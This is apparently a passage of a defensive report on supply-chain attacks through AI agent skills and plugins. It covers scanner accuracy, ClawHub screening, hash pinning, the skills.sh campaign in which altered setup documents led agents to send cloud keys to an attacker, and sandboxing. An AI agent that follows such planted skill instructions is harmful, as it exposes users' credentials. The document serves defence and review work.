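If the registry blocked every skill that the 95% scanner flagged, it would remove 13 harmless skills for each malicious one. Their publishers would complain, and some would take their work elsewhere. For nine in ten blocked skills to be malicious at the same recall, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 17 of the 99,840 harmless skills. Automatic blocking therefore makes sense when the evidence is rarely wrong, such as when many antivirus engines recognise a file as malware or a skill sends a fake password from the sandbox to an unexplained address. If a language model flags a skill as suspicious, that is a reason for someone to read it.

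The same scanner is much more useful for choosing which skills people review. A randomly chosen skill in this registry has a one in 625 chance of being malicious, and a flagged one has a one in 14 chance. Reviewing all 2,149 flagged skills at an hour each would take one person about 269 working days, or 14 hours for each malicious skill found. Reviewing all 100,000 skills at 20 minutes each would take over 33,000 hours. Passing the scan is also some evidence that a skill is safe, since only eight of the 97,851 unflagged skills are malicious, but one of those eight could have a quarter of a million users.

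At the registry with 2,000 submissions a day, six of them malicious, this scanner would raise about 46 flags a day. Six reviewers could split these and spend an hour on each. Even with that much time, they might start dismissing flags out of habit, because seven in eight would be false alarms. Planting a few known malicious skills among the flagged ones would show whether they were doing so.

A scanner's flags are more likely to be right during an attack, when a larger share of skills is malicious. If 10% of the 100,000 skills were malicious, the same scanner would flag 9,500 malicious skills and 1,800 harmless ones, so 84% of its flags would be right. A registry could reasonably block flagged skills more readily during a known campaign and relax the rule afterwards.

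### How ClawHub's screening developed

ClawHub has more published data on its screening than any other registry. After security companies reported hundreds of malicious skills, it added VirusTotal scanning in early February 2026 (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*). According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub packs each skill into one file and looks up the file's hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no analysis of that file, ClawHub uploads it. VirusTotal then scans it with its antivirus engines and Code Insight, a language model that reads the whole package.

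ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight judged "benign", left suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also began rescanning listed skills every day. OpenClaw said the arrangement was "not a silver bullet" and that a harmful instruction in ordinary language would not match a virus signature.

OpenClaw also had an AI agent look for risks that antivirus software cannot detect, and it developed this into ClawScan. According to Unit 42, VirusTotal and ClawScan were ClawHub's main screening from February to May. On 1 June, OpenClaw announced it was adding SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that combines rules with a language model. OpenClaw says ClawScan now receives the results from VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a set of pattern rules, along with information about the skill's origin and moderation history. It then labels the skill clean,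 suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings do not block a skill by themselves.

That is a sensible choice, because SkillSpector flags so many skills. Koc and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenClaw or NVIDIA, published results for 67,453 skills as of 31 May. SkillSpector raised advisories on 48.7% of them, while VirusTotal flagged 7.8% and the pattern rules flagged 6.6%. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer received a SkillSpector risk score of 100 but a clean verdict from ClawScan. Both results were defensible, because the skill's use of the user's existing login was a real risk, but the skill disclosed this and needed the login to do its job.

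ClawScan's final verdicts were 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious. Blocking 206 skills is manageable, but the 25,504 suspicious ones are too many for people to review, since that would take about 8,500 hours at 20 minutes each. The "suspicious" label therefore becomes mostly a warning to users, who can easily ignore it when it appears on more than a third of skills.

These verdicts come from a language model, so they can't show how accurate the screening is. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which uses the same data, says that "Clean means nothing objected." Xiong and Zhang did compare ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, discussed their disagreements, and flagged 69 as needing review. The scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of such skills,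 after weighting for how the researchers chose the sample.

A flag in that study meant a definite concern about privacy, money or something similar, so a flagged skill was not necessarily malicious. The sample came from only 276 skills whose archived files exactly matched the scanned version, so the results may not hold for the whole registry. They are still the best available check on ClawHub's scanners, and even the best scanner missed more than a third of the skills that concerned the reviewers.

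Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills still available for download. ClawHub's automated checks had passed some of them. Three delivered or helped to deliver malware, and the other two were money-radar and letssendit.

We can't infer much from only five cases about how often the screening failed, because Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined or how many the screening had correctly blocked. *MalSkills* confirmed 230 malicious skills in its ClawHub collection, which was gathered around March. Both results predate SkillSpector's arrival, but there is little reason to expect that it would have changed them much, because it had raised an advisory on only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawScan called malicious.

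### Why several scanners can miss the same skill

Suppose three scanners each miss 20% of malicious skills. Multiplying 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 to get a combined miss rate of 0.8% is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that a malicious skill one scanner has missed is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

Now suppose that in 20 of every 100 malicious skills, the harmful part is on an outside server and the package itself looks harmless. Three scanners that examine only the package could each catch the other 80 and miss those 20. Together they would still miss 20%, and adding a fourth scanner of the same kind would not change that.

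Real scanners fall between these extremes. They share blind spots when they examine the same files, follow similar rules or use the same language model. In the *MalSkillBench* tests, the Cisco and Tencent scanners both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, so both could have missed a malicious instruction that the model misinterpreted. Some malicious skills are also harder for every scanner to detect, such as a biased financial adviser compared with a crude password stealer. Three passes, like those the copied TrojanPony skill received on skills.sh, can therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than three independent passes.

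The ClawHub data are only weak evidence that the scanners' miss rates can be multiplied. Among the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal failed to flag 27.2%, the pattern rules 87.4% and SkillSpector 93.2%. Multiplying these rates predicts that all three would miss 22% of the skills, which is close to the 24% (50 skills) they did miss. But ClawScan received the scanners' results before giving its verdict, and the 206 don't include any malicious skills that went undetected.

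The scanners' disagreements can be misleading in the same way. Koc and colleagues found that all three scanners flagged only 468 of the 67,453 skills, and that 81.9% of flagged skills had a flag from just one. On skills.sh, *Context Matters* found that all five scanners flagged only 33 of 27,111 skills. Most flagged skills are probably harmless, so the low overlap mainly shows that the scanners raise different false alarms. It doesn't show that they catch what the others miss, though some do, since VirusTotal examines files for malware while SkillSpector looks mainly at instructions and requested access. Finding out whether the scanners miss the same malicious skills requires skills that people have judged without looking at the scanners' results.

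Combining scanners also has drawbacks. If a registry acts whenever any one scanner flags a skill, false alarms accumulate, and 52.8% of all skills on ClawHub had been flagged by at least one scanner. If it acts only when every scanner flags a skill, it misses more malicious ones. *MalSkillBench* added two general security tools to each of the best skill scanners. Requiring all three to flag a skill cut false alarms to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but recall fell to about 36%. No combination did noticeably better than the skill scanner alone.

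A registry gains more from adding a different kind of evidence, such as a sandbox run after a file scan, than from adding more of the same kind. It should still measure the share of known malicious skills that both checks miss, rather than calculate it from each check's miss rate.

### How long a test run needs to be

A sandbox run shows only what a skill does during that run. A skill may act only on a certain date, after several uses, or when the user opens a particular kind of file. If that condition does not arise during the test, the log looks the same as a harmless skill's. Liu and colleagues' 60-second runs may have missed dormant triggers for this reason. *MalSkillBench* allowed 360 seconds, but it tested for a known harm and gave the agent a request meant to activate the skill. A registry testing an unknown skill does not know which harm to look for or which request would activate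 the skill.

Running the skill again with different requests and files improves the odds, though slowly. Suppose a harmful action occurs in one session out of 20, at random. A single run has a 5% chance of showing it, and ten runs have a 40% chance. It takes 59 runs to reach 95%, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is just under 0.05. For the registry with 2,000 submissions a day, the machine time would be as follows:

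| Test for each skill | Machine-hours per day | Machines running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 60 seconds | 33 | 2 |
| One run of six minutes | 200 | 9 |
| 59 runs of six minutes | 11,800 | 492 |
| One run of 24 hours | 48,000 | 2,000 |

These figures exclude the cost of the people who read the logs and of the language model that drives the agent. The model could easily cost more than the machines. Koc and colleagues consider sandbox testing the most accurate signal of risk, but describe it as hard to afford for a whole registry.

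Running a test for longer and repeating it solve different problems. A 24-hour run can expose a skill that waits a few hours before doing harm, but not one that acts only when it finds a payroll spreadsheet, if the sandbox doesn't contain one. Fifty-nine runs with the same notes transcript may reveal little more than one. Testers learn more by varying the requests, the files and the date on the sandbox's clock, and by testing the skill in each agent product they intend to approve.

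A practical registry would give every skill a short run and save longer tests for a few, such as those whose code checks the date or counts its own uses, those that fetch remote content, and those about to reach a large audience. A reviewer who finds a condition in the code can also set up the sandbox to meet it, which takes much less testing than waiting for it to happen by chance.

Remote content limits a test run just as it limits a manual review. *MalSkills* tested the public version of Liu and colleagues' pipeline on the 57 skills that their study had confirmed as malicious and that could still be retrieved. The pipeline detected only six. The paper doesn't explain why, but servers that had gone offline since the original test could account for some of the difference. A registry should therefore keep the full log of each run, including whatever the skill downloaded, because a second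 run may not reproduce it.

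## Making sure the installed skill is the one that was reviewed

A reviewer's approval applies only to the files the reviewer examined. If the notes formatter passes its scan and test run on Monday and its publisher replaces the script on Tuesday, users who install the skill on Wednesday get a version nobody has approved. This is true even if the name, publisher and version number are the same. It is also true if the change is harmless, because someone has to examine the change to tell whether it fixes a typo or steals passwords.

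The reviewer therefore has to record exactly which files the approval covers, and users need a way to confirm that they have the same ones.

### Names that can move and hashes that can't

A version number is a poor record of which code was reviewed because it can stay the same when the code changes. In October 2026, Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, repaired serious flaws in the programming language PHP. Cognition's *Fixing Critical Node & PHP Flaws* (2026) warns that the repaired software still reports its old version number, such as 8.3.6. Anyone who checked only that number couldn't tell the repaired copy from the vulnerable one.

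A content hash, the fingerprint of a file's contents described earlier, is a better record.

Most skills are kept in Git, the version-tracking software that GitHub is built around. Four terms matter here:

- A commit is a saved snapshot of all the files in a repository. Git identifies it by a 40-character hash, computed from the files and a few details such as the date and the previous commit.
- A branch is a name for a line of work, often "main". It points to the newest commit and moves whenever someone adds another.
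- A version tag is a name, such as v1.0, that someone attaches to a commit. It normally stays there, but people with enough access to the repository can move it.
- A lockfile is a list of the exact versions of everything a project uses, usually with a hash for each.

Suppose the notes company saves commit A on Monday and labels it v1.0. It saves commit B on Tuesday, and on Wednesday someone moves the tag. A user who installs the skill receives:

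| What the user asks for | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| The branch "main" | A | B | B |
| The tag v1.0 | A | A | B |
| The hash of commit A | A | A | A |

By Wednesday, two people who asked for v1.0 can have different skills. The hash can't be switched to different contents like this, because it is computed from the contents. If the company deletes commit A, a request for it fails instead of returning something else, so anyone who depends on the skill should keep their own copy.

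Red Hat recommends that publishers direct users to tagged releases and protect the tags from being moved. This helps against a thief with limited access, but a publisher who turns hostile can remove the protection.

Anthropic documents an optional field that pins a Claude Code plugin to an exact commit. Red Hat also claims that Claude Code's marketplace offers no content-hash pinning, but this is true only of catalogue entries that leave the field empty. Users can pin the catalogue itself only to a branch or tag, not to a commit, so whoever maintains it can change the plugin pins. GitHub added a similar field to its Copilot command-line tool in a pre-release of version 1.0.70.

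Anthropic also allows a plugin to come from outside Git, as a zip file, an npm package, or a folder that a command produces on the user's machine. A commit hash doesn't identify any of these, so a reviewer has to hash the files that arrive.

### How to check an installed copy

A company could check its skills as follows.

1. Record the SHA-256 hash of every approved file, including templates, settings and hidden files. Note who approved them, when, and for which agent product.
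2. Keep this list where the skill's publisher can't change it. Someone who can replace both the skill and the list can make them match.
3. Fetch the approved version by its commit hash, or from the company's own copy.
4. Recompute the hashes on the user's machine before the agent loads the skill. Compare the file names too, so that an added or missing file counts as a mismatch.
5. Refuse to load the skill if anything differs, and alert the reviewer.
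6. Treat every update as a new submission, and write a new list only after it has passed.

Suppose the approved notes formatter has three files. The hashes below are invented and shortened to six characters.

| File | Approved | On the user's machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 7c1e09 | 7c1e09 | Match |
| insert.py | 40ba7d | e92531 | Mismatch |
| template.docx | b36df8 | b36df8 | Match |

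The agent should refuse the whole skill, not only the changed script, because SKILL.md directs it to run that script. The mismatch doesn't show what changed or why, so the reviewer asks the company, which says that version 1.1 corrects the order of dates. The reviewer then compares the two copies of insert.py to see whether that is the only change.

The hashes show that two of the three files are unchanged, so the reviewer has less to read. But the reviewer should still consider the new script together with the old instructions, and repeat the test run. A script that now saves an extra copy of the notes might be harmless on its own, but not if SKILL.md tells the agent to share everything in the folder where the copy is saved. Accepting version 1.1 changes only one line of the list, but it is a new approval.

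An attacker could also leave the three files unchanged and add a fourth. All three hashes would still match, so step 4 compares the file names.

*Your AI Agent's Plugins Are Not Verified. Seal Fixes That* proposes a standard, Seal, that works similarly. A lockfile called seal.json records the SHA-256 hash of every plugin file. The agent recomputes the hashes before loading the plugin and flags or blocks any change, depending on the settings. The lockfile is kept in the team's project, so colleagues can see changes to it in ordinary code review, and it works for people who use different agents. Seal depends on agent makers adopting it, or on a separate tool that its developer was still writing.

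The post compares Seal to the lockfiles that npm and Go already use. The methods are comparable, but developers' tools often rewrite those lockfiles automatically during an update. The lockfiles record what code a project uses, but they don't show that anyone has read it. A skill lockfile would be no better as evidence of review if people regenerated it whenever a mismatch interrupted their work.

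### The skills.sh campaign

In August 2026, Zenity reported the family of skills mentioned earlier, which had 1.7 million downloads. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces how the skills gained users before they became harmful.

On 2 July, an attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name resembling that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's repository, including its skills. The skills.sh registry showed the first installs on 5 July, when the skill files were still identical to the originals. The next day, the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository. On 11 July, the attacker changed the skills by adding the same setup document in seven places. Agents that followed the document ran a program that sent cloud keys, passwords and other credentials to the attacker.

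The altered skills were already eighth on the registry's trending list that day. They stayed available for 22 days, until Zenity Labs noticed them. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

The same attacker also published two harmful packages on PyPI in July. People discovered one in under two hours and the other within an hour. PyPI has had years to attract companies that scan new uploads, which probably explains some of the difference.

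The 1.7 million figure counts downloads, not victims. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* repeats this warning. The registry counts repeat installs by the same person, and the total combines several skills that refer to one another. Several each had nearly 300,000 installs. If most users installed all six skills together, the total would represent about 283,000 installations of the set, still including repeats. Some of those users' agents may never have opened the setup document. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people lost credentials.

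Pinning would have protected anyone who approved the skills between 5 and 10 July. Their copies would have stayed clean, and an attempt to update would have produced a mismatch. But on 11 July the trending list showed only 46,600 installs across the six skills, so most of the 1.7 million probably came later. Someone who pinned the skills on 12 July would have pinned the harmful version. That person needed a test run or a check on the publisher, which could have shown that the repository didn't belong to Paperclip.

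Install counts were also misleading because a listing kept its count when its clean files were replaced with altered ones. A registry could reduce this problem by showing how many people have installed the current version and when its files last changed.

### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, the security company AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not check that the code they installed matched the pinned version, a flaw it called Plugin4Shell. Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) points out that pinning had been the industry's response to poisoned marketplaces, so the flaw weakened a protection that many reviewers relied on.

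Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the fix in August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix found |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it, because it is retiring the product for most users |

Users could easily have overlooked the Claude Code fix. The release notes for version 2.1.179 don't mention it, so a company that relies on them to decide when to update would have seen no reason to hurry. As of 18 September, the flaw also had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a known flaw, so security tools that use those numbers to find outdated software would not have flagged the older versions.

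An administrator should therefore pin each skill and also set a minimum version for each agent. For Copilot and Gemini CLI, Digital Matters recommends controlling who can add plugin sources. Companies that use Copilot can do this centrally, because GitHub lets administrators restrict installation to approved marketplaces and block particular plugins. A separate program that hashes the installed files, as in step 4, would also catch a mismatch that the agent missed.

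### Remote content and dependencies

A pin covers only the files in the package. If the notes formatter downloads its template from the company's website each time it runs, all three hashes can still match after the template changes. Zenity found skills that looked harmless but retrieved an attacker's instructions or installed malicious packages when they ran.

Red Hat describes the same problem with MCP servers. A plugin's files may give only the address of a remote server, whose operator can change what it returns without changing the plugin's repository, so there is no new commit to prompt a review. An allowlist of the servers an agent may use doesn't solve this. GitHub's version identifies servers by address, command or name, so it controls which server the agent contacts but not how that server behaves.

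Dependencies can change in a similar way. Suppose the formatter's script uses a document library and accepts "version 2.0 or later". Two users who install the same approved skill a month apart could receive different versions. An instruction in SKILL.md to install a package by name alone is looser still, because the agent fetches whatever is current. Through one malicious skill, Zenity found hundreds of package names that someone had reserved but left empty. A reviewer who looked up one of these names would have found nothing harmful, but the owner could have added malicious code the next day.

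A reviewer can deal with outside material in three ways:

| Choice | Suitable for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid it | Code and instructions that the skill fetches when it runs | Rules out some useful skills |
| Copy it into the package | Templates, reference documents and small libraries | The copy becomes outdated, and someone has to replace it |
| Restrict and monitor it | Information that has to be current, such as exchange rates | The content can still change between checks |

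Remote code and instructions should be forbidden by default, because either can change everything the skill does, and an honest publisher can usually include them in the package. The formatter's template belongs in the package too, where the list of hashes covers it.

Copying a library into the package keeps its contents from changing but also makes the skill's publisher responsible for its security fixes. Larger libraries are usually better left outside the package and listed in a lockfile. The lockfile has to include each library's own dependencies, with a hash for every library, and the installer has to reject anything that doesn't match. Red Hat recommends combining lockfiles with Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes dependency updates, so that publishers find out when a pinned version needs replacing.

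Restriction works best when the skill needs only a narrow kind of data. A currency skill could accept only a number from one named address. An attacker could then falsify an exchange rate but couldn't give the agent new instructions. A skill that searches the open web can't be restricted so tightly. Its approval should state that it covers only the package, not the pages the agent will read, and the user has to rely more on limits to the agent's access.

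This choice also applies to remote MCP servers, because outsiders can't hash a program running on someone else's computers. A company can save the server's list of tools and their descriptions, and ask about any change. This check would still miss a server that kept the same descriptions but began copying the data it received. If the data is sensitive, the company should prefer a server it can run itself from a pinned copy.

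### Automatic, delayed, staged and reviewed updates

Pinning blocks security fixes as well as harmful changes. On 21 October 2026, the PHP and Node.js projects released fixes for flaws that could let outsiders run code on affected computers. Cognition notes that container images (packaged copies of a program and the software it needs) don't receive the PHP fix if a project has pinned them by hash. The project keeps using the vulnerable version until someone enters a new hash.

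Automatic updates deliver such fixes quickly, but they would deliver a harmful change like the one on 11 July just as quickly. None of the surveys of skills described earlier shows how many updates repair a flaw and how many introduce harm, so there is no general answer to which risk is greater, and it depends on the skill. The notes formatter has a short script and no network connection, so users who stayed on version 1.0 for a year would probably miss little more than new features. Waiting is riskier with a skill that uses several outside libraries to open files from strangers.

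A company can choose between three slower policies, or combine them:

| Policy | What it relies on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed: install each version after a fixed wait | Someone else discovering the harm first | The harm goes unnoticed for longer than the wait, or an urgent fix arrives late |
| Staged: install on a few machines first | Harm appearing on those machines, and someone watching | The harm appears later, or the first machines hold valuable credentials |
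| Reviewed: install after someone approves the change | A reviewer recognising the harm | The reviewer misses it, or a backlog holds up fixes |

A delay takes the least effort of these measures, and its value depends on how quickly other people find problems. Waiting one day would have avoided both of the attacker's PyPI packages. Waiting two weeks would have avoided the harmful version of postmark-mcp, which entered a public database after nine days. It would not have avoided the altered Paperclip skills, which remained available for 22 days.

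The company must also count the wait from the skill's latest change. A rule requiring only that a skill had been listed for a week would have admitted the Paperclip copies on 12 July, the day after the attacker altered them. Delays would become less useful if everyone adopted them, because fewer people would run a new version early enough to notice a problem. They would still help, because researchers and automated scanners would examine the new version.

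Staged updates limit the number of people affected. If a company with 500 computers first installs an update on ten of them for a week, a harmful version reaches only 2% of the machines. But if one of the ten belongs to an administrator whose password gives access to everything else, an attacker could still reach the other systems. The ten should therefore have limited access and contain fake credentials, like those in a sandbox.

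Ordinary use on ten machines can also reveal behaviour that a short test would miss. In the earlier sandbox example, the harmful action occurred in one session in 20. If each machine runs five sessions, the chance of seeing that action at least once is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), provided that someone reads the logs.

Of the three policies, only review requires someone to examine the change before it runs on any of the company's working computers. A company with 30 approved skills, each updated once a month, would need 15 hours a month for review at half an hour per update. Comparing hashes keeps this manageable by showing which files to read.

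For most companies, the sensible default is to pin every skill, review each update, and roll it out in stages if the skill has broad access. Routine updates from publishers the company doesn't know well merit an extra delay. Urgent fixes need a reviewer available the same day. If nobody can review a fix in time, the company can turn the skill off until someone does, which avoids both the known flaw and the unreviewed update.

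The faster route shouldn't skip the review, because attackers can exploit urgency too. The day after the PHP and Node.js fixes appeared, Cognition released a plugin that finds affected projects and repairs them. A company with a strict two-week wait couldn't have used it until 5 November, when it might have been too late to help. But 28 of the ClawHavoc skills offered to keep users' software up to date, and a company in a hurry could have installed one of those instead.

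## Limiting what an installed skill can do

Some malicious skills will pass every check described so far. Even the excellent scanner in the earlier example missed eight of 160, and comparing hashes would only confirm that a user had an exact copy of one of those eight. A company therefore also has to limit the harm a skill can do once it is running. That harm depends largely on what the skill can access, which the company can restrict without knowing which skills are malicious.

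Least privilege means giving a skill only the access its task needs. Most skills start with far more because they inherit the user's access. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this ambient authority, meaning that the skill can use every password and key its host can reach, although nobody authorised it to use any particular one.

Suppose a small company has a skill that sorts invoices. It reads PDFs from an "incoming" folder, looks up each supplier in an online accounting service, moves the invoice to that supplier's folder and enters a draft bill. An employee approves the payments later. The employee runs the skill in Claude Code on a laptop with the default settings, using an accounting key that also allows payments.

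| Resource | What the skill needs | What its script gets by default |
|---|---|---|
| Files to read | The 120 invoices in the incoming folder | Every file the employee can open |
| Files to change | The incoming folder and the suppliers' folders | Every file the employee can change, including the agent's settings |
| Network | The accounting service | Any address |
| Accounting key | Permission to look up suppliers and create drafts, for about an hour | Everything the key allows, until someone cancels it |
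| Other credentials | None | Saved passwords and cloud keys on the laptop |

An employee who approves the script in Manual mode hands over everything in the right-hand column.

### Declarations and enforced limits

A publisher could state in a skill's description that the skill reads only invoices. A reviewer can compare that statement with the skill's files, but the statement doesn't stop the skill from reading anything else. An instruction in SKILL.md telling the agent to stay in one folder doesn't stop it either, because the model may not follow the instruction and a malicious publisher would leave it out.

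The "allowed-tools" field only removes permission prompts in Claude Code. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, does not read the field, so a skill in an SDK-based agent gets whatever tools the host application grants, regardless of what the skill's author declared.

An agent program can also apply its own permission rules. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks these rules against the text of a command before the command runs. This works well for blocking a whole tool but less well for the invoice script, because a rule that allows the script to start doesn't control which files the script then opens.

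The operating system can limit what a skill's script does while it runs. It checks each attempt to open a file or make a connection and blocks any outside the limit, regardless of what the model decided or what the script's name suggests. This is the kind of limit to rely on against a malicious skill, because a skill can get past it only if the limit has a flaw or someone has left a gap in it.

### What a proof about declarations covers

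Bhardwaj's SkillFortify is meant to make declarations more useful by checking them before installation. It covers eight kinds of resource: files, the network, environment variables (settings that programs can read, often including keys), shell commands, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. For each one, a skill declares an access level of NONE, READ, WRITE or ADMIN, and each level includes those before it.

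The tool then extracts commands, web addresses and similar items from the skill's files and infers the access they require. For example, a web address implies at least READ access to the network, and a request that sends data implies WRITE. The skill passes if the inferred level is no higher than the declared level for each of the eight resources. If the invoice skill declares NONE for access to other skills but its instructions call one, the tool infers WRITE and reports a violation.

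The proof has two steps. The inferred level is at least as high as any access the skill actually uses, and a skill that passes has an inferred level no higher than the declared one. So for every resource:

actual access ≤ inferred access ≤ declared access

SkillFortify checks the second inequality. The first depends on the tool having found every relevant operation, and Bhardwaj states that the guarantee covers only the operations it extracts. The theorem doesn't apply to a command that a script assembles while it runs, or to an address that a script reads from another file. It also excludes anything that depends on how a model interprets the prose. This exclusion is large because most of the problems in Liu and colleagues' malicious skills were in the instructions file, although SkillFortify does extract commands that are written out there.

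The levels are also too coarse for the invoice skill because they don't distinguish one folder from another, or the accounting service from a stranger's server. The skill legitimately needs WRITE for both files and the network, so a malicious version could read the employee's saved passwords, send them to a stranger's server, and still pass this check. SkillFortify's separate pattern rules might still flag it.

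Another theorem covers skills while they run, but it assumes a correctly built sandbox that checks every action against the declaration. SkillFortify doesn't include such a sandbox, and Bhardwaj presents this part as a design for later work.

In tests, SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. Bhardwaj generated all 540 skills for the tests, and pattern matching alone was enough to catch all 250. The results are therefore little evidence of the proof's value, and he warns against attributing the lack of false alarms to the proof. A company using the method would also have to write most of the declarations itself, because the skill format doesn't require publishers to supply them.

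### How the enforced limits work

A company can use a command sandbox to restrict the shell commands an agent runs, or it can isolate the whole agent in a container or virtual machine. A container gives the agent access only to the folders that someone has connected to it. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, separates the agent from the laptop more strongly than a container does.

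Isolation has to cover both files and the network, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* emphasises. A skill that can read a private file and contact any address can send the file away. Blocking network access may not be enough if the skill can alter system files, because it may be able to restore that access.

A network allowlist names the destinations that a process may contact. The process usually has to connect through a proxy, a separate program that refuses connections to any destination not on the list. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends allowing outbound traffic only to approved endpoints. The entries need to be narrow. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can create a way to send data out, presumably because anyone can open an account there. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't check what data is sent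 to an approved destination.

Credentials can be limited in what they permit and how long they last. A proxy can also keep the real credential away from the skill. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a key, and its proxy inserts the real key only in requests to chosen addresses. This requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. A skill that sees only the placeholder can't steal the key for later, but it can still use the key through the proxy while it runs, so limiting the key's permissions matters as much as hiding it. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issues narrower credentials inside it.

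User confirmation is best kept for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as paying a bill or deleting records. The request should show the actual action and come from the agent program or the service that will carry it out. If the skill writes the summary the user reads, a malicious skill can misrepresent the payment.

### The invoice skill with limits

The company could set up the invoice skill as follows.

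1. Run the whole agent in a container that can reach only the incoming folder and the suppliers' folders. The agent's configuration is read-only there.
2. Allow connections to the accounting service and the model's provider, without which the agent can't work.
3. Create an accounting key that can only look up suppliers and enter drafts, and that expires after an hour. A proxy outside the container holds the real key.
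4. Have an employee approve payments in the accounting service, which highlights any bill whose bank details differ from the supplier's previous ones.

| What a malicious version tries to do | Before the limits | After the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Steal saved passwords and cloud keys | It can | The container doesn't hold them |
| Read payroll files | It can | The container doesn't hold them |
| Send invoices to a stranger's server | It can | The proxy refuses the connection |
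| Take the accounting key and use it later | It can, until someone cancels the key | It never sees the key |
| Pay a false bill | It can | It needs an employee's approval |
| Change the agent's settings to affect later sessions | It can | The files are read-only |
| Misfile or delete invoices | It can | It still can, in the connected folders |
| Put the wrong bank details in a draft bill | It can | It still can |

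The container still needs access to the agent's credentials. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if someone turns off Codex's own restrictions inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's credentials.

A single false bank account number in a draft invoice could still cost the company more than a stolen password. But the remaining risks affect only invoices, which the company can back up and check, rather than everything on the employee's laptop.

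### How skills leak credentials in practice

Chen and colleagues measured how often skills expose credentials, whether by accident or on purpose. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that SkillsMP, a large marketplace, had listed by 12 February 2026. Automated filters flagged 3,156 that appeared to handle credentials in a risky way.

The researchers ran each of these in Claude Code three times with an ordinary request, then three more times with hostile instructions planted in material the skill would read. Each run took place in a container with fake keys. A skill went on to manual review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that met this test and judged 437 careless and 83 malicious, together 3.1% of the sample.

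The malicious share alone is 0.49%, about three times the rate Liu and colleagues found a month earlier, partly on the same marketplace. The two studies used different methods and definitions, so the difference doesn't show that attacks tripled.

The most common mistake in careless skills, accounting for 1,007 of 1,371 problems (73.5%), was leaving in code that prints a credential to the screen, which programmers often write for testing. In an ordinary program, only the user would see the credential. But agents feed a script's printed output back to the model, so the credential becomes part of the conversation, and someone who can influence the conversation may be able to extract it.

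Of the 520 skills, 283 leaked credentials consistently without an attack. The other 237 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs, but did leak when the researchers planted hostile instructions. The paper's figure of 466 skills (89.6%) leaking during normal execution overstates what happens in ordinary use, because at least 183 of them must come from the second group.

A network allowlist is meant to stop skills like the 68 that sent credentials to an attacker. It would do little about the 394 that exposed credentials in printed output, because the agent passes that output to the model. Placeholders would help with many of those, since the script would print the placeholder instead of the credential. They wouldn't help when a skill obtains a new credential while it runs, as one Google Workspace skill did before printing its access tokens. Chen and colleagues want agent makers to remove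 anything that looks like a credential from a script's output before the model receives it.

Another 107 skills had credentials written into their own files. Limiting what a skill can do on the user's computer can't protect those credentials, because everyone who downloads the skill already has them.

### Which agents confine skills by default

The vendors' documentation describes very different starting points. These are the defaults, with the date of each description:

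| Product | Are skills confined by default? |
|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer (June 2026) | Yes. The operating system blocks network access and writing outside the current workspace |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud (June 2026) | Yes. It runs in a container, offline once setup has finished, and OpenAI removes configured secrets before the agent starts work |
| Claude Code on the user's computer (October 2026) | No. Its command sandbox is off until someone turns it on |
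| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud (November 2026) | Yes. It runs in a virtual machine with a network allowlist |
| OpenClaw (February 2026, according to Bhardwaj) | No. Skills run with the agent's full privileges |

Codex's defaults would have stopped the invoice skill's script from contacting a stranger's server unless the user approved the connection. OpenAI describes the local limits mainly in terms of file writes and network access, so an administrator should check separately which files a command can read.

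Claude Code's sandbox restricts less than many users probably expect. Sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, and no network address is approved in advance. But they can still read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless someone lists the files to block. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. Hooks and local servers have the user's full access. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is believing that the sandbox restricts everything.

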